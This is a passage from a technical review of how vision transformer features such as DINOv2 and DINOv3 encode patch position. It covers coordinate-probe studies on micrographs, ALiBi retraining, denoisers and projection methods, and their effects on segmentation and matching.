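Ranzinger and colleagues measured the map's contribution using a score they call fidelity, which is the variance of the model's features in transformed views divided by the squared error in predicting them. Higher is better. The map raised fidelity slightly for every model and upsampler they tested. When doubling the resolution of DINOv2-large, FeatSharp reached 3.96, and the map accounted for 0.12 of that, or about 3% less error. For the first SigLIP, the map reduced the error by about 1%. These gains do not measure the full effect of position, because the rest of FeatSharp can also learn to remove fixed patterns.

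On COCO object detection, FeatSharp raised SigLIP 2's average precision from 52.7% to 55.9%. The gain was 6.5 points for small objects and only 0.3 for large ones, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the extra detail in the tiles. Ranzinger and colleagues did not report a detection score for the map alone.

*AnyUp*, a later upsampler, could use FeatSharp's denoising step as a first stage, but the trained weights were not public when its authors submitted the paper. They also think that training with parts of images already teaches their upsampler to mostly ignore positional artefacts, but they did not test this separately.

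## How much position remains and what removal costs

Pawlowsky and colleagues directly measured how much position remains in features by training linear probes to predict patch coordinates from them. They compared a range of models, then several treatments of DINOv2. A better segmentation score after denoising or view averaging does not show how much position was removed, because both treatments also improve features in other ways.

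### How the probe study works

The main test uses 100 electron micrographs from a collection of 22,000. Pawlowsky and colleagues drew about 16 images from each of six of the most uniform categories, including powders, fibres and porous sponges. These images have no preferred direction, so a probe that finds a patch's coordinates must be using the model's own position signal. The team repeated the test on 100 photographs of everyday textures and 100 images of white noise. The textures are a less clean test because some contain real gradients of colour, contrast or depth.

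The researchers fit a separate probe to each image, using a random 2.5% of its patches. The probe is a linear regression from the features to the row and column coordinates, both scaled from 0 to 1. They do this six times per image with different samples and average the scores on the held-out patches.

The micrographs are 600 to 800 pixels on a side, so with 14-pixel patches a probe is trained on only about 45 to 80 patches. Each feature from the small DINOv2 has 384 numbers. A regression with more weights than examples can fit its training patches perfectly and still fail on all others, so only the held-out score is meaningful.

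Three checks support the method. Scores were low for every model tested when random values replaced the coordinates. Holding out whole regions instead of scattered patches made little difference, so the probe does more than interpolate between neighbours. A small nonlinear network showed the same trends as the linear probe.

### Scores before any removal

An R² score is easier to judge as a distance. Coordinates spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, so the typical error of a probe is about $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/12}$ of the image side. Always guessing the centre gives an error of 29%. These are the results on micrographs:

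| Model | Position encoding | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small-plus | rotary | 0.97 | 5% |
| DINOv2, small | learned | 0.86 | 11% |
| CLIP | learned | 0.12 | 27% |
| EVA-02 | rotary | 0.09 | 28% |

The type of encoding does not determine the score, since each type appears once near the top and once near the bottom. Training seems to matter more. The DINO models and MAE, which learned without labels, keep a strong position signal, whereas models trained on class labels or captions keep little. EVA-02 learned from CLIP's features and scores about the same as CLIP.

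The segmentation model SAM complicates this pattern. It started as an MAE model and then learned from labelled masks, yet its score is relatively high. Pawlowsky and colleagues could not tell whether the signal remains from the MAE training or whether segmentation preserves it by requiring a prediction for every part of the image.

Model width also affects the comparison. This CLIP is a base-size model with 768 numbers per feature, so its probe has twice as many weights to fit from the same few patches. But the base DINOv2 is equally wide and still reaches 0.76, so width cannot explain CLIP's score of 0.12.

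Each probe uses only one image, so these scores do not show whether position takes the same form in every image. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested this by fitting a probe to one micrograph and applying it to other images. For the small DINOv2, R² was 0.80 on the original micrograph, 0.59 on a different micrograph and 0.49 on a texture photograph. Much of the position signal is therefore shared, even between different kinds of image, which is good evidence for approximate input invariance. The drop could mean that position varies somewhat between images, or that a probe fitted to a few dozen patches picks up accidental patterns in one image's content.

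### Scores after removal

The same probe gives these scores for the small DINOv2 after three treatments:

| Treatment | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 11% |
| Four most positional channels set to zero | 0.84 | 12% |
| Trained denoiser | 0.80 | 13% |
| Retraining with ALiBi | −0.06 | 30% |

The first two treatments leave most of the linearly readable position information in place. The denoiser also weakens the left-right signal but strengthens the up-down one. When Pawlowsky and colleagues clustered denoised features of textures such as bubbles or a steel alloy, the clusters tended to split the image into upper and lower parts.

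They do not explain this shift. The denoiser may have learned it from its training photographs, which have a typical top and bottom but no typical left and right. A block trained to output content could learn that low patches usually show ground, and apply this to a micrograph, which has none. Training a denoiser on photographs and upside-down copies would test this.

The negative score for ALiBi does not mean that position is present in reverse. Suppose a probe's predictions scatter around the centre with variance $v$ and have nothing to do with the true coordinates. The mean squared error is then $1/12 + v$, and

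$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/12 + v}{1/12} = -12v$$

A score of −0.06 corresponds to $v = 0.005$, or a scatter of about 7% of the image side. An overfitted probe would produce this kind of scatter on features that contain no linear trace of position.

### Retraining with a distance penalty

Under ALiBi (attention with linear biases), patch $i$ gives patch $j$ an attention weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(q_i^\top k_j - m\,d_{ij}\big)$$

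where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two patches and $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pawlowsky and colleagues divide all distances by the largest one and set $m = 1$ everywhere. The farthest patch then gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight it would get without the penalty. This is a mild preference for nearby patches, but it applies in every layer.

They also measure distance as if the left edge of the grid joined the right edge and the top joined the bottom. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, so the encoding does not distinguish a corner from the centre.

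Image edges can reveal a patch's absolute position even when attention uses only relative position. In a row of four identical blank patches with a class token, for example, each patch might attend equally to the class token, itself and every patch to its left. The leftmost patch then attends to two vectors, the next to three, then four and five, so the class token gets 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of the patches' attention, respectively. Because the class token's vector differs from those of the blank patches, each patch receives a different update.

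A rotary model could recover absolute position from offsets alone if patches at different positions give the class token different shares. This is one possible route, and it is unavailable if the row wraps around and the weights depend only on distance, because every patch then gives the same share. In a single-layer test by Pawlowsky and colleagues, a rotary layer could reproduce a grid of coordinates, but an ALiBi layer could not.

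The retraining has four steps:

1. Take the trained small DINOv2, set its position embeddings to zero and freeze them.
2. Add the distance penalty to every attention layer.
3. Train the model for 15 epochs on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels to reproduce the original DINOv2's features, with the four most positional channels set to zero. The loss is based on cosine similarity.
4. Train for five more epochs on photographs of 518 × 518 pixels, at a tenth of the learning rate.

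Training on features that still contain position can reduce positional information, because a model without access to a patch's location can at best learn an average over the places where such a patch occurs. The same happens to a student when random shifts hide the teacher's coordinates. Some position could still get through where the content itself indicates location, as sky does. Pawlowsky and colleagues also tried the procedure on the small-plus DINOv3 and again found less positional information across its channels and layers.

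The result depends on keeping $m$ fixed. When each attention head could learn its own $m$, long-range gradients returned in the coloured feature maps. The researchers think heads with different ranges can together rebuild position over several layers.

Even with $m$ fixed, an all-zero image produced bars in the ALiBi model's feature map. In exact arithmetic, identical patches with identical sets of distances must have identical features. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that rounding errors accumulated, and the bars disappeared when they added enough random noise to the distances. The bars may also be much weaker than they look, because a coloured map can stretch tiny differences over the full range of colours. When the input image was random noise, the map showed no structure. A blank image can therefore suggest a position pattern that hardly exists with other inputs, which is another reason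 not to rely on it alone.

### Segmentation with many labels and with few

To check that retraining preserved the content of the features, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained linear probes for segmentation. They also retrained a DINOv2 in the same way with no position encoding at all. The scores are mIoU:

| Features | Pascal VOC 2007 | Pascal VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small DINOv2 | 68.0% | 76.2% | 24.0% |
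| Retrained, no encoding | 68.9% | 75.7% | 23.5% |
| Retrained with ALiBi | 69.2% | 76.9% | 23.9% |

ALiBi causes almost no loss in performance here, but its gains are also small. The largest is 1.2 points on VOC 2007, where the model without any encoding gains 0.9 points, so most of that improvement is not specific to ALiBi. All scores are lower than those in other studies because the probes were trained only briefly.

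Position can have little effect on a linear probe trained with plenty of labels. In another test, Pawlowsky and colleagues transformed each VOC 2012 image, computed its features, reversed the transformation on the features and applied the trained probe. A shift that wraps around the edges lowered DINOv2's score only from 76.2% to 76.0%, although it moved the content to different places in the grid.

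Turning the image upside down lowered the score to 47.6%. Position encoding is not the main reason, because the model without any encoding fell almost as far, from 75.7% to 48.2%, and the ALiBi model fell from 76.9% to 49.9%. The features of upside-down content must differ from those of upright content, so equivariance fails badly under this flip, which is a problem for methods that average over upside-down views of photographs.

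Position does more harm when labels are scarce. In another test, Pawlowsky and colleagues labelled five micrographs of nickel alloys with a few scribbles per class and trained a classifier to segment 17 others. The classifier used vision transformer features together with simple ones such as blurs and edge detectors. With the fewest scribbles, it reached 57% mIoU with ALiBi features and 29% with DINOv2 features. With more scribbles, the best scores were 75% with ALiBi and 69% with DINOv2. The gap would narrow like this if scattered labels gradually stopped the classifier from using location to identify material. The denoiser did slightly worse than the untreated DINOv2.

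Low positional bias alone does not make a model better. The researchers repeated their sparse-label segmentation with DINO, DINOv2, MAE, SAM, CLIP, a supervised classifier and the ALiBi model. When they used only transformer features, models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, beat the supervised ones despite having stronger positional bias, probably because their features capture content in more detail. When the researchers added the simple features, models with less positional bias did better. The ALiBi model performed best in both cases.

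### Where the ALiBi model does worse

The ALiBi model has trouble with objects that cover many patches, as the enlarged picture of a dog showed. Enlarging an image from 518 to 1,246 pixels on a side makes an object cover almost six times as many patches, yet the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3 remain consistent across the object.

The distance penalty is probably not the only cause, because the model without any encoding does slightly worse. The enlarged image is also 2.4 times as wide as any the retrained models had seen. Training on larger images might help, since without the 518-pixel stage the model could not separate a cat's head from its body in larger images.

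The penalty also takes more memory on larger images because it needs a distance for every pair of patches. That is about 1.9 million numbers at 518 pixels and 63 million at 1,246.

Dropping position encoding entirely avoids that problem but creates another, because two patches with the same pixels then always get the same feature. In one photograph, a cat's white shoulder became indistinguishable from the white background. A battery researcher needs to tell an empty patch in a wide pore from one in a crack inside a particle, but these would also get the same feature. ALiBi can distinguish them because it gives more weight to a patch's surroundings.

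### Position can be easy to read and still do little harm

Cuttano and colleagues describe positional bias as much weaker in DINOv2 than in DINOv3, although probes easily recover position from the features of either model. Both can be true because similarity between features depends on the size of the position component, while probe accuracy depends mainly on whether the component is present.

Suppose a feature consists of a single number $cp$, where $p$ is the patch's position from −1 to 1, and a content vector $z$ of length 1. A probe can recover $p$ exactly by dividing the first number by $c$, however small $c$ is. The inner product of two features is

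$$y \cdot y' = c^2\,p\,p' + z \cdot z'$$

so halving $c$ cuts the contribution of position to a quarter.

Now take a reference patch at the left edge, where $p = -1$. In a new image, the correct match has the same content but lies at the right edge, so it scores $1 - c^2$. A wrong patch at the left edge, whose content has similarity $s$ to the reference, scores $s + c^2$. The wrong patch wins if

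$$2c^2 > 1 - s$$

If the two contents differ clearly, with $s = 0.5$, this requires $c$ to be above 0.5. If they are nearly alike, with $s = 0.98$, any $c$ above 0.1 is enough. The probe would have an R² of 1 in every case.

The matching results fit this account. Projecting out noise-image directions hardly changes DINOv2's keypoint scores but raises DINOv3's nearly to the same level. At the loosest threshold, DINOv3 trails DINOv2 by 7.0 points before projection and by 0.7 points after it. However, the noise image might capture DINOv2's position directions less well than DINOv3's, and Cuttano and colleagues did not run a coordinate probe on the projected features to check this.

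In practice, a probe's score can depend somewhat on the size of the position component. When the probe has fewer training patches than channels, a standard fit favours directions in which the features vary a lot, so it could miss a very small position component. DINOv2's high score from a few dozen patches suggests that its position component is not tiny, at least on micrographs.

Rescaling the features also changes the size of the position component without removing it. After standardising every channel to the same spread, Pawlowsky and colleagues found that gradients looked weaker in coloured maps. A classifier could still use the position signal, and k-means on the standardised features still grouped some textures by location.

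### Why DINOv3 carries so much position

Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring is a cause of the position information in the features. Gram anchoring keeps the similarities between patches stable during training. If those similarities already reflect position, preserving them would preserve position too, especially in plain areas where content contributes little.

This is plausible, but Gram anchoring isn't necessary for a position signal, because position is also readable in DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, which don't use it. It could still make the signal larger. Rotary encoding alone is not enough, because EVA-02 also uses it and scores only 0.09. Testing the idea would require comparing probe accuracy and matching errors in two models that differ only in Gram anchoring.

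The strength of the positional signal also depends on the layer. *AutoRASOR*, from September 2026, takes its features from layer 5 of the 12-layer small-plus DINOv3. Its averaged similarity maps show less positional bias there than in layers 7, 9, 11 and 12. The channel probes of Pawlowsky and colleagues show the same trend in DINOv3 but the opposite trend in DINO and DINOv2, so an early layer of those two models would be a poor choice for avoiding position.

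Positional bias would interfere with how *AutoRASOR* operates its microscope. It divides the current view into 14 × 14 patches and repeatedly zooms in on the patch whose feature is least similar to those of the patches it has already chosen. If the features strongly encoded position, it could pick patches from opposite corners that show the same structure.

Layer 5 features work well enough for this purpose. In a test on simulated materials, selecting patches at random took on average 1.7 times as many samples as selecting them with these features to cover the same range of physical properties. But *AutoRASOR* does not report the same test for the last layer, and it gives no numbers for its similarity maps. It is therefore unknown whether, or by how much, layer 5 describes content less well than the last layer.

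### Tasks that need position

Removing position may hurt object detection. The denoiser's developers first trained a detector directly on the cleaned features and saw no improvement over the raw ones. They suspected that a detector needs positional information to predict box coordinates.

They then added fixed position embeddings, made of sines and cosines of the coordinates, to the cleaned features. With DINOv2, average precision on Pascal VOC was 81.9%, compared with 81.4% for the raw features. Adding the same embeddings to the raw features raised their score only to 81.5%, so the embeddings do not explain the whole gain. The team did not report a score for the cleaned features alone, so it is unclear how much removing position lowered precision. Adding position back in a known form at least lets users choose when to include it.

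Position can also be informative in materials science, because layered materials have a real direction. For example, in a micrograph of a battery electrode and the metal sheet that collects its current, height in the image helps identify the layer.

Removing the model's position signal does not erase differences that are visible in the image. The ALiBi model still shows a vertical gradient in a photograph of a dog because the blur changes with distance from the camera. Losing the position signal would matter most for layers in an image that look alike up close and differ mainly in position.

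### Methods that no common test has compared

Only a few tests compare removal methods directly. Cuttano and colleagues compared projection with view averaging for DINOv3, using segmentation on COCO from one example image. Raw features scored 54.5% mIoU. Averaging over four random views increased the score to 55.7%, and averaging over twelve increased it to 56.5%. Projecting out noise-image directions instead gave 57.6% with a single run of the model.

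The views may have put averaging at a disadvantage. They included perspective distortions and upside-down flips, and the flips change DINOv2's content features considerably. Averaging over only shifts and left-right flips might work better on photographs.

The main comparisons cover these methods:

| Test | Model | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate probe on micrographs | DINOv2 | Channel zeroing, denoiser, ALiBi |
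| Alloy segmentation with few labels | DINOv2 | Denoiser, ALiBi |
| Segmentation from one example | DINOv3 | View averaging, noise-image projection |
| Linear probes for segmentation and depth | DINOv2 | Denoiser, student trained on averaged views |

None of these tests covers subtracting a per-position average, removing directions found by a trained position predictor, or fitting a content field to each image. There also seems to be no direct comparison of the denoiser with noise-image projection and no coordinate-probe score for projected or view-averaged features.

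A shared test could run all the methods on the same DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and report scores for both coordinate probing and keypoint matching. It would need to fit coordinate probes both to each image separately and to many images together, because subtracting the average guarantees a low score only for the probe fitted to many images.
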